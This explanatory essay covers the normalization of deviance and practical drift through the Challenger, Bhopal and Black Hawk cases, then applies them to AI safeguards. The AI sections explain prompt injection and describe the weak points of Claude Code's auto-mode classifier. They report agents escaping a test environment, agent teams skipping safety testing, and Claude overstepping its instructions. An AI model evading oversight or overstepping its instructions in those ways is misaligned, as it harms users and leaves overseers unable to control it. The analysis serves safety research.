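The Presidential Commission that investigated the Challenger accident concluded that managers at NASA and its contractor at first did not see the joint's faulty design as a problem, then did not fix it, and finally accepted it as a risk of flying. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared the decisions to Russian roulette, in which each survival encourages another turn. The public concluded that managers under schedule pressure had knowingly broken safety rules.

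The sociologist Diane Vaughan began with the same view and chose the case as an example of misconduct. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) explains how the documents changed her mind. More than a year into the research, she examined the three most controversial alleged violations and found that all of them complied with NASA's rules. For example, the commission had taken "waive" to mean "ignore," but at NASA a waiver was the signed record of an exception granted after the extra review that a launch constraint required.

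Other apparent evidence of recklessness had an ordinary explanation. The phrase "acceptable risk" appeared in the engineering charts for other shuttle parts as well as the boosters, because NASA required engineers to decide before each launch whether the risks they could not eliminate were acceptable. An engineer's 1985 warning of "catastrophe" used an official category that also covered more than 700 other parts. Before the final launch, managers and engineers had agreed that the boosters were safe enough to fly, and the engineers who opposed that launch had written the earlier assessments.

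Vaughan found that NASA had repeated the same five steps for years. Engineers noticed a sign of danger, the organization officially acknowledged it, engineers analyzed it, officials accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. The first acceptance set a numerical standard, and a successful flight made it a precedent for the next decision. NASA therefore judged each new anomaly by a standard it had already loosened to accept earlier ones. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, because NASA came to accept as normal what had been a warning under its own earlier standards.

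The evidence seemed less alarming at the time than it did afterwards. Vaughan describes some signals as mixed, because a damaged flight led to a repair and then to several undamaged flights. Others were weak, because they followed from conditions that engineers did not expect to recur. Once damage became frequent, it came to seem routine. In *System Effects*, Vaughan points out that NASA always halted flights to correct clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, but argues that each safe return reinforced the belief that the O-ring problem was tolerable. Before the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, NASA had similarly grown used to foam breaking off and striking the vehicle.

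Roger Boisjoly, the contractor's engineer who objected most strongly to the launch, complained that Vaughan's explanation made the participants sound like puppets. Engineering analysis supported each of NASA's decisions, so Vaughan does not reduce the agency's reasoning to "nothing happened last time." If Vaughan is right, stricter enforcement of the rules would not have prevented the accident. A company can likewise follow all its review procedures and still remove a safeguard it needs.

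### Fine-tuning and near misses

Success can also lead people to weaken the system they are judging. William Starbuck and Frances Milliken (1988), in *Challenger: Fine-Tuning the Odds Until Something Breaks*, argued that repeated success makes people more confident of further success. Safety margins then look like waste, so people trim them to save time or money. Each cut lowers the real chance of success, but if nothing fails, it seems safe to cut more. Starbuck and Milliken expected this to continue until something serious went wrong.

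Their account explains why a company might go on to remove a second and third safeguard. In the example, confidence grows over two years without incidents, while the expected number of serious incidents rises tenfold. Some safety margins are excessive, though, and engineers also make systems affordable by trimming them in response to experience. The mistake is taking too much reassurance from a short record.

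Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, found that people often treat near misses as successes, when they should take them as evidence that a period without accidents doesn't prove safety. In one experiment, participants, including NASA staff, judged a project manager who had cut corners on an unmanned spacecraft. Some read that the mission succeeded, some that it failed, and some that a flaw appeared but luck saved the mission. The manager's decisions were the same in all three versions, but participants rated the lucky manager much like the successful one and well above the one whose mission failed.

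In another experiment, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to drive it through a storm that might damage it. Those who knew that earlier drives through storms had ended safely were more willing to take the risk, even though participants had been told the odds of damage. The decisions were hypothetical, but the result fits what happened after mission 51-B. People could read that flight as evidence that the back-up worked or that the joint had come within one O-ring of failure.

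### Evidence from AI companies

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in December 2025, when writing about prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or other text, and an AI system that reads the text follows them. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes his central argument that companies let model output trigger consequential actions even though they know models do not follow instructions consistently. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so the companies become less cautious or skip human oversight, and they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security."

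The statistical point is correct, and it applies more strongly to attacks than to O-rings, because whether an attack happens depends partly on what the attacker could gain. A weak system may have a clean record because it doesn't yet control anything worth stealing. Once the system gets access to payments or private files, that record is no longer evidence of safety.

The argument is weaker as evidence about AI companies, because the passage Willison quotes describes patterns visible in products and does not document how any company decided to relax a safeguard. Willison also summarizes normalization of deviance as getting away with "ignoring safety protocols," which is close to the explanation Vaughan rejected. Companies may be ignoring protocols, or they may be following their own procedures and reaching the wrong answer, and an outsider who sees only the product cannot tell which.

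Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, make a broader case. They draw on *Challenger*, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019, and identify four mechanisms:

- Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle, so that people who urge caution have to prove that something is unsafe.
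- False assurance from prior success treats the absence of disaster as evidence of safety.
- Structural secrecy, a term from Vaughan, means that the division of labor and lines of reporting keep information about danger from people who could act on it.
- Erosion of independent oversight occurs when regulators and the companies they regulate become too close.

Barkett and colleagues argue that all four are at work in AI companies, but their evidence for each differs. The most direct testimony, which concerns structural secrecy, comes from safety researchers who left AI companies and publicly criticized how their employers weighed safety against products. One of them, William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, testified to the US Senate in 2024. According to Barkett and colleagues, several of these accounts describe standards eroding as one deployment after another passed without visible trouble,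 which is the process Vaughan described. But these witnesses had left because of disagreements, and Barkett and colleagues leave a systematic comparison of their accounts to future research.

The public evidence on oversight is fairly solid. AI companies write their own safety frameworks, run many of the tests and decide whether they have complied. Barkett and colleagues compare this to Boeing, whose employees did much of the certification work that the US aviation regulator nominally oversaw. But they also call AI governance "embryonic," which suggests that independent oversight is still undeveloped rather than eroded.

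The argument about production pressure relies much more on analogy. Barkett and colleagues state that the burden of proof has shifted as it did at NASA, but support this mainly with general work on AI races, some of it from before 2020. They cite no record of a release decision in which staff had to prove that a model was unsafe.

False assurance is the mechanism most relevant to removing safeguards, and the evidence for it is also mostly indirect. Barkett and colleagues argue that each generation of models released without catastrophe makes stricter standards harder to defend, but they do not name a safeguard that a developer relaxed for that reason. They cite OpenAI's report on the July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. The incident is good evidence that containment can fail, but it does not show that OpenAI had weakened containment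 because of earlier successes.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They say they have no "smoking gun" and that one would also expect safety staff to leave and safety frameworks to be revised at companies learning under difficult conditions. Engineers can inspect an O-ring after a flight, but it is often unclear whether a model's odd behavior is a warning. AI companies are also more aware of these risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage, although awareness may not be enough if the pressures remain.

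They chose their three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they accept that such cases show how the process works but not how often it ends in disaster. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found similar dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. The review makes it more plausible that AI companies have these dynamics too. It also means that finding them at a company is weak evidence of how close it is to an accident, since many organizations with the same habits have presumably avoided one.

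Barkett and colleagues recommend stronger and more independent safety teams, and they also propose a way to test their diagnosis. Changes to companies' safety frameworks should follow new information about risk if the companies are learning, but should follow competitors' moves and become more permissive over time if they are normalizing deviance. Researchers could begin with the revision histories that companies have already published.

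## How separate teams weaken one stack without seeing it

NASA's managers had evidence of the O-ring damage when they accepted it. In many large organizations, though, each team knows what it has changed in its own layer of safeguards but little about the other layers, so the whole stack can weaken considerably without anyone deciding to weaken it.

### Rasmussen's three boundaries

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied industrial safety, gave an influential account of this process in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He pictured everyday work as movement within a space that has three boundaries. The company fails economically if it crosses the first, and the workload becomes more than people will put up with if it crosses the second. The third is the limit of acceptable performance, and crossing it can cause an accident.

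Instructions never settle every detail of a job, so people try out different ways of working. Rasmussen likened these small variations to the random motion of gas molecules. But managers steadily push for lower costs and workers steadily look for ways to save effort, and both pressures tend to move the work toward the safety boundary. Safety campaigns counter these pressures, but Rasmussen thought they work only while the organization keeps them up. A wider safety margin may not last either, because people adapt to it and use it up.

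People can work close to a dangerous boundary if they can tell where it is. *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, an earlier paper by Rasmussen, gives the example of driving through Paris at rush hour, which people survive because they can see the effects of their mistakes and correct them at once. Defense in depth removes this feedback. When a worker bypasses one of several defenses, the others still hold and nothing visible happens, so the shortcut seems harmless. The fault it leaves behind can stay in place for months.

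When several teams each run part of the defenses, how far one team can safely relax its own depends on which defenses the other teams have already relaxed, and it usually can't learn that from its own work. Rasmussen concluded that when pressure to cut costs dominates, the defenses in such a system are likely to "degenerate systematically through time."

The longer faults stay hidden, the more likely it is that every defense will be out of service at once. Suppose each of four independent defenses is out 1% of the time. All four will be out together one hundred-millionth of the time. If faults occur just as often but take ten times as long to find, each defense is out 10% of the time and all four are out together one ten-thousandth of the time, a 10,000-fold increase. Rasmussen therefore expected more benefit from finding hidden faults sooner than from making them rarer. He also wanted operators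 to treat the assumptions behind a plant's original risk analysis as conditions to monitor throughout its life. He observed that companies typically used the analysis to get a design accepted and then stopped consulting it.

Rasmussen illustrated the model with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, the ferry that capsized in 1987 after leaving Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. His diagram traces the accident to the design of the ship and harbor, cargo, passengers, scheduling and the ship's operation. Added equipment, overloaded trucks and excess passengers had reduced the ferry's stability. Managers had transferred it to Zeebrugge, where the berth differed from the one at Calais, and the docking procedure had changed. Time pressure and the crew's working patterns encouraged unsafe shortcuts.

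People in different parts of the business made these decisions at different times, each trying to run their own operation economically. An investigator working backward can easily see how the decisions combined, but Rasmussen argued that the people who made them could not, because they could not see the state of the other defenses.

### Bhopal

In December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released over 40 tons of highly toxic methyl isocyanate, according to the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012). Marais and Leveson's *Archetypes for Organisational Safety* puts the toll at 200,000 injuries and at least 2,000 deaths.

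The Bhopal plant belonged to an Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company that published its own investigation in March 1985. Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Bhopal* (1985), which summarizes the investigation, explains that between 450 and 900 kg of water got into a storage tank and started a runaway reaction. Four systems that could have given warning or limited the release were shut down, disconnected or on standby.

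| System | Purpose | State before the leak | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Keep the tank near 0°C | Off since June; tank at about 15–20°C | Cost, according to campaigners |
| Temperature alarm | Warn of a reaction | Disconnected | Probably the warmer tank |
| Scrubber | Treat escaping gas with caustic soda | On standby since October 23; needed a manual start | Production had stopped |
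| Flare tower | Burn escaping gas | Out of service from an unknown date | Maintenance |

These losses were connected. Shutting off the refrigeration seems to have led staff to disconnect the temperature alarm, which was set for a cold tank and was useless on a warm one. They could have reset it to a higher temperature instead. The scrubber went on standby when production stopped, although the tank still held 41 tonnes of the chemical. The bulletin notes that people disabled many of the safety features without recognizing that a hazard remained after production ended. It attributes the scale of the disaster to "incremental degradation of previously well designed safety measures."

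The missing systems also left little time to respond. By 11 p.m. on December 2, shortly after a shift change, the tank's pressure had risen about 50% in 40 minutes. It was still within the normal range, so the operator assumed nothing was wrong. Soon after midnight the pressure went off the scale. A supervisor ran to start the scrubber's pumps, but the gauge showed no flow, although later investigation suggested the pumps had worked. Union Carbide acknowledged in its report, quoted in *The Crime of Union Carbide 03*, that a colder tank would have slowed the reaction and left considerably more time.

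There is better evidence for the state of each system than for the reasons behind it. The Los Angeles Times' *Water in Tank Blamed for Bhopal Toxic Gas Disaster* reported that Union Carbide faced lawsuits worth billions of dollars and that its chief investigator said the team could not promptly interview the people involved. Still, the company had little to gain from inventing safety failures at its own subsidiary. According to ICMR, India's medical research council, an Indian government committee independently listed the refrigeration, the safety measures and the neutralization equipment among the failures that might explain the disaster.

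The explanation that managers turned off the refrigeration to save money comes from *The Crime of Union Carbide 07*, a page on a campaign website. It blames one plant official for shutting down the refrigeration, the scrubber and the flare. If that is correct, at least one person could have foreseen the combined loss. Bhopal is therefore strong evidence that a plant can lose its safeguards one by one over six months, but weaker evidence that divided responsibility was the cause.

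### Practical drift and the Black Hawk shootdown

Divided responsibility is much easier to see in an accident over northern Iraq. On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in clear weather, killing all 26 people on board. Scott Snook, an Army officer and organizational researcher, developed the idea of practical drift to explain the accident. In practical drift, what people do slowly moves away from written procedure.

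*Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams* (Bisbey, 2014) explains Snook's account, in which people first write rules for the worst case, when several units would have to coordinate closely. On most days the units hardly depend on one another, so much of the procedure seems unnecessary, and each unit adapts its methods to its own work. Because nothing goes wrong, the adapted methods become routine, and new staff may learn them as the normal way to do the job. When an unusual situation makes the units depend on one another again, each expects the others to be following the written rules, even though it no longer follows all of them itself.

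The fighters and helicopters belonged to an operation protecting Kurdish refugees. Its rules required fighters to search the no-fly zone for hostile aircraft before any other allied aircraft entered. But the helicopters flew so often to Zakhu, a town just inside the zone, that they had received an exception. Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, found that nobody had told the fighter pilots about it. The pilots believed there were no friendly helicopters in the area.

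The two groups could not talk to each other either. The helicopters stayed on the radio frequency meant for the journey to the zone, while the fighters switched to the one meant for use inside it. The operation's commander later testified that subordinates had described this arrangement to him as a safety measure, because the helicopters lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios. The fighter pilots had instructions to turn off anti-jamming when talking to several other types of aircraft, but not Black Hawks. Six months earlier, helicopter pilots had complained that fighters kept locking their radar onto them and had asked for a way to communicate. They got new radios only after the accident.

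Several other safeguards failed. The crew of a radar plane was controlling both flights and knew that the helicopters were in the zone, but did not tell the fighter pilots. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the US Congress's investigative office, found that each fighter made a single pass, so fast and so far away that its pilot was unlikely to see the helicopters' markings. The pilots also failed to report the unidentified aircraft to an officer on the radar plane who had the authority to stop the attack.

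The case only partly fits Snook's definition. The exception for flights to Zakhu was official, and the commander knew about the radio arrangement, so these were changes to the rules as well as departures from them. In both cases, one group adapted to its own circumstances while the other kept relying on the original plan. Drift may not explain the whole accident. Officers told GAO that the F-15 pilots had discipline problems and an intense rivalry with F-16 pilots, which may have made them quick to shoot.

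Practical drift differs from the normalization of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA, where officials loosened the standard itself. In practical drift, the written standard stays the same while practice moves away from it. There may be no warning to discuss and no meeting where anyone accepts a risk. Safety writers often confuse the two. Baron (2018), in *Procedural Drift*, applies Vaughan's term to aircraft mechanics who skip an inspection because "it never leaks," which is closer to what Snook meant by practical drift.

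An organization that has normalized a deviance needs someone to compare today's standard with the original one, while an organization that has drifted needs to find out what its teams actually do. Bisbey points out that stricter rules can make drift worse, because they widen the gap between the procedure and the daily work and start the cycle again.

### Four teams at an AI developer

At an AI company, the research team might train the model to refuse harmful requests while the infrastructure team runs the classifier, the product team sets the rate limits, and a trust-and-safety team reviews suspicious accounts. At the miss rates used earlier, 10 of the 10,000 harmful attempts made each year succeed.

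Suppose every team now makes one modest change. The researchers retrain the model to reject fewer harmless questions. The infrastructure team skips the classifier's slowest checks at busy times, the product team raises the limits for paying customers, and the reviewers read a smaller share of flagged accounts. Each change increases that layer's miss rate by half. Any team that tests its change against the original stack will see successful attempts rise from 10 to 15 a year. Together, the four changes raise the total to about 51 a year, because the increases multiply. Adding up the four reported increases would give a total of only 30.

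If the company tolerates at most 20 successful attempts a year, it can accept any one of the four changes but no two together. This is Rasmussen's point about defense in depth. Whether the infrastructure team's change is safe depends on what the product team did last month, so no one can tell by examining the classifier alone.

One team's change can also mislead another. If the reviewers get most of their cases from the classifier and the classifier starts flagging less, their queue shrinks. That looks like a drop in attacks, and a manager could reasonably use it to justify cutting the review staff.

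Teams may take less care because other layers exist. Marais and Leveson describe an Air Force system with a relief valve and a backup that an operator could open if the first one failed. When the first valve stayed shut, a light on the control panel indicated that it was open, so the operator left the backup closed and the system exploded. The light was wired to show only that power had reached the valve. The engineers had missed this mistake because the backup made them confident that they didn't need to check the wiring. A research team that counts on the classifier could tolerate weaknesses in the model's refusals for the same reason.

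Snook's theory also implies that the four teams may not discover the problem until they suddenly need one another. They can work separately on an ordinary day, but when a new jailbreak spreads online, the researchers may need weeks to retrain the model and will rely on the classifier and the reviewers in the meantime. They will probably assume that the classifier and the review team are still as the company described them at launch.

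Unlike ferry companies and air forces, AI developers can test the whole stack at any time by sending it harmful requests and counting how many succeed. The test would show the combined effect of the four changes even if no team knew about the others' changes. But somebody has to be responsible for running it and acting on the result.

### Diffusion of responsibility

Rasmussen's decision makers could not see the whole picture, but people may also see a problem and leave it to someone else, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In an experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, participants heard what seemed to be another person having a seizure. As tianpan.co's *The AI Bystander Effect* (2026) recounts, 85% of those who thought they were the only witness intervened, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could also hear it.

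It's also hard to hold any one person responsible for the result of an organization's decisions, because many people contribute to them in different ways. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, calls this the problem of many hands. Slaw's *AI and the Diffusion of Responsibility* (2026) describes how organizations respond when asked who manages the risks of AI. Some say they have a committee, and others say the IT department has approved the system. Each answer is reasonable, but together they can leave nobody clearly in charge of the risk.

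An experiment with AI agents offers an analogy. Shen, Zhu and colleagues found in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* that groups of agents may behave worse than one agent working alone. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason in *Aligning AI Teams*. In one task, agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which in this exercise was always fatal if missed. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

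In some runs, one agent did the whole job. In others, a project manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all using the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases the software caught was 59 percentage points lower when the team built it than when a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, but only 1 and 5 points for the two least capable.

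Another AI model then read the transcripts and found that Mythos Preview teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to discover that it would harm patients, and to try to fix the harm if they discovered it. Across all five models, single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than teams. Adjusting statistically for these three behaviors reduced the difference to 4 points. This drop is consistent with the behaviors causing the gap, but does not prove that they did.

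Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not reliably help either. Results were better when the manager named one agent as safety lead and gave it authority to change any part of the program. The most reliable approach combined a safety lead with written safety requirements and raised the average score by 32 points.

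A second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, gave weaker results. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the three behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models. They also note that an agent is often right to stay within its assigned task, since agents that go beyond their instructions can also cause harm.

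Unlike a company's staff, the agents had no budgets or careers to protect, and they were building a new system in a single session rather than maintaining one for years. The experiment is still a useful warning against the common remedy of telling everyone that safety is their responsibility, which did much less for these teams than giving one member the job and the power to do it.

### The hindsight objection

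Rasmussen and Snook worked backward from disasters. An investigator who knows the outcome can pick out the shortcuts that led to it and ignore all the ones that caused no harm. Bisbey acknowledged in 2014 that researchers had gathered all their information about practical drift in response to accidents.

Some of Rasmussen's own observations strengthen the objection. He noted that people almost never follow rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can go on strike by doing exactly that. He also noted that after an accident, it is easy to find somebody who broke a rule. If departures from procedure are that common, finding that some preceded a disaster proves little about what caused it. The case studies also leave out companies that drifted for years without an accident.

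The theory is also hard to refute because it attributes weakening safeguards to pressures toward lower cost and less effort, and improving safeguards to safety campaigns that push back. Rasmussen claimed that if the immediate cause of such an accident had been prevented, something else would very likely have triggered it later, but nobody can check that claim in a single case. Official investigations of the Black Hawk shootdown identified over 130 mistakes, and Leveson and colleagues observe that the main accounts of the accident explain it in different ways. With so many mistakes to choose from, theorists can find support for several theories.

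Drift theorists can reply that some of the evidence predates the disasters. Bhopal's refrigeration had been off for six months, and the helicopter pilots had complained six months before the shootdown. Investigators did not imagine these changes afterwards, but it still takes hindsight to single them out as the ones that mattered.

Rasmussen's explanation implies predictions that could turn out to be false. If defenses decay because nobody notices when they stop working, those that fail silently should decay faster than those whose failure causes immediate trouble. The decay should also slow once people can see the state of the whole stack, which is the remedy Rasmussen favored. Marais and Leveson intended their models of organizational decline to help people examine a decision's possible side effects in advance, but they were proposing a method and had not yet tested it.

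A real test would have to begin before any accident. Researchers would choose several organizations, define in advance what counts as weakening, and regularly record the condition of every safeguard, noting improvements as well as declines. They would need to watch what people do, because Baron warns that much procedural drift happens out of sight. Accidents are too rare to serve as the outcome, so the researchers would measure how often simulated failures or attacks get through. They would also need comparison groups, such as safeguards that fail visibly or companies where one person oversees the whole stack. The experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues had a proper comparison group, but it tested how responsibility spreads within one project, not how safeguards decay over years.

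AI developers would be good subjects for such a study. Classifier thresholds and rate limits are software settings, so a company can keep an exact record of every change. The two kinds of classifier error also differ as Rasmussen's theory requires, because customers complain quickly when a classifier blocks harmless work, but people rarely complain when it lets a harmful request through. If the theory is right, developers should correct excessive blocking much faster than excessive leniency, and the stack's overall miss rate should rise gradually between full tests. A miss rate that held steady for years at companies under strong commercial pressure, where different teams run each layer, would count against the theory.

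## Human review: approvals, risk assessors and expert testers

Human review is among the slowest and most expensive safeguards, so developers have strong reasons to replace it or act without it. The best-measured case is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. During 2026, a classifier replaced users as the approver of most of the agent's actions, and Anthropic published enough figures to work out how much protection the human check had added.

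### Approval fatigue

In its original default mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic sees these high rates as a sign of approval fatigue.

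An approval rate alone can't establish that. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of commands. Anthropic also notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they are willing to push back. But people can reject a plan simply because they want the work done differently, which is seldom a reason to reject a routine command.

Users' settings are stronger evidence. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written rules approving some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts altogether. Many users had effectively stopped reviewing the agent's actions before Anthropic replaced human approval.

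Research from outside the company supports this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action, such as running privileged commands or using the internet, without looking closely. The share was only slightly lower among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code (61%, compared with 67% for the rest). It was higher among those who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents (70%, compared with 43% for the rest), and this gap remained after adjusting for how much they used agents. The answers are self-reported and the sample is not representative, but the results give little support to the idea that better-informed users would read the prompts.

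Fatigue is only part of the problem. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that people may also keep approving out of habit or a need to keep moving.

Approval prompts are often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) traces the problem to the permission screens of older software, which few people read or understood. Agents add a further difficulty, because the information needed to judge an action may lie in earlier steps.

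### How auto mode works

Auto mode sorts each action into one of three groups. Actions that only read or search go ahead, as do any the user has approved through a narrow rule. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can inspect and undo them later. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier, which is itself a Claude model.

The classifier runs a fast yes-or-no filter, set to err on the side of blocking, and then a slower second stage that reasons through whatever the filter flags. In Anthropic's tests on 10,000 actions from its own staff's sessions, the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%, which Anthropic accepted in return for far fewer interruptions.

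The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it reads. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to allow an action, and prevents instructions hidden in a web page from reaching it. A separate probe scans incoming content for such instructions. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

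Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode on March 24 as a research preview for Team plan customers and advised using it in isolated environments. It became available to all users on July 10 and the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14. Enterprise customers and people using Claude through the API or cloud providers had to opt in for a few more weeks. According to Aleinikov's *Claude Code Modes Compared* (2026), a version released in late September starts terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode on every plan and provider, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* confirms the new default. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow.

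### What the planted commands showed

To compare the classifier with human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. They blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

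Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that people approved, while people blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. Those two numbers are enough to fill in the rest:

| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone misses 116 commands, or 11.0%. If the two checks failed independently, requiring approval from both would cut the miss rate to 0.110 × 0.864, or about 9.5%. Together they actually miss 110 commands, or 10.4%. People caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so they added even less than independence would predict.

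In a leave-one-out test, dropping the human check from the pair lets 6 more commands through, and dropping the classifier lets 800 more through. Human approval was close to redundant against these commands. If one prompt in a thousand concerned a dangerous command, users would also have to answer about 175,000 prompts to stop one that the classifier had missed.

The result depends on how a developer combines the two checks. The calculation above lets either one block an action. Suppose the classifier instead referred the commands it flagged to the user for a final decision. The testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked, so at that rate 916 of the 1,053 would get through, including the 116 that the classifier missed. That is slightly more than with no classifier at all. People might take more care over a rare prompt that came with a warning, but the study did not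 test that.

### Whether fewer prompts would restore attention

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue had a large effect, but even fresh testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands, so showing them fewer prompts might not help much.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. In a second group, a model referred only ten actions to people, including all seven unrequested ones, and people blocked 53.9% of the seven. A third group wrote their own rules in advance, mostly choosing to have the agent ask them, and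 then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions it asked about.

Fewer prompts brought no visible improvement, although 18 actions may be too few to tire anyone. Some of the unrequested actions were also fairly harmless, such as calling an airport to confirm a flight. Yan's participants still blocked a much larger share than Anthropic's testers, perhaps partly because the prompts described each action in plain language.

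*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as limited and argues that sending every action to a reviewer can be less safe than sending only some. It also found that reviewers agreed only moderately about which of 125 agent actions were risky, so even an attentive reviewer may approve an action that another would block.

Each tester in Anthropic's study saw only one planted command, so it is unclear whether one person in seven reads every prompt carefully or everyone reads about one prompt in seven. If there is a careful minority, the change of default could make them less safe. Anthropic's engineers acknowledged in March that for someone who carefully approves every action, auto mode is "arguably a regression." Such users can switch back, and the August change did not affect defaults that users had pinned.

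### Dangers unlike the planted ones

Unlike the planted commands, which were clearly dangerous, many real mistakes depend on what the user meant. Anthropic found that in most of the classifier's misses among the 52 real actions, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

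Users know what they meant, so human approval could add most where the classifier is weakest. The planted commands could not show this. The 17% miss rate is also uncertain because it is based on about nine misses, and the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic drew some of the 52 actions from sessions where an employee had refused them, so people had caught at least some of these dangers.

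The three-way sorting of actions leaves another gap, because edits to project files never reach the classifier. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside stress test using requests that didn't make clear what the agent was allowed to do. The miss rate was high, partly because agents made changes by editing those files.

The classifier and the agent may also share blind spots, since both are Claude models. Withholding the agent's explanations stops it from persuading the classifier, but does not stop the two from making the same error. Studies of other models have found that their mistakes overlap considerably. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands could not measure this overlap, because Claude had not proposed those commands. The higher miss rate on Claude's own actions, 17% compared with 11%, is consistent with a shared blind spot. But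 those actions were also more ambiguous, and Anthropic used an earlier version of the classifier to test them.

### How far to trust the vendor's evidence

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. It reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans complete about 25% more code changes. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than developers working on a live database. But knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made them more careful.

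The company's supporting evidence includes a comparison of sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own modes and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The comparison also leaves out sessions that were never flagged, and an AI model graded the sessions.

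Two outside firms ran further tests. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack each of three Claude models with hidden instructions, and none succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models with no permission checks, so the test is much stronger evidence about the models than about the classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, supplied attacks designed to get past the classifier. After Anthropic made improvements, the classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and it also fell on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

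The evidence supports replacing the approvals that most users actually gave. Anthropic set out to compare auto mode with an average user clicking through prompts, a low but realistic standard. The results don't show that the classifier is better than careful review of a few important actions, and Anthropic still recommends reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems by hand.

### The human checks that remain

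Even in auto mode, Claude must ask before taking certain actions that Anthropic lists as never approved automatically, including using tools that the user has specifically asked to approve and making certain deletions of critical files. Users can also choose plan mode, in which Claude cannot edit files until they accept its plan. Given how often people reject plans, reviewing them may be a better use of attention than approving single commands, but Aleinikov observes that plan mode is no longer the usual first step.

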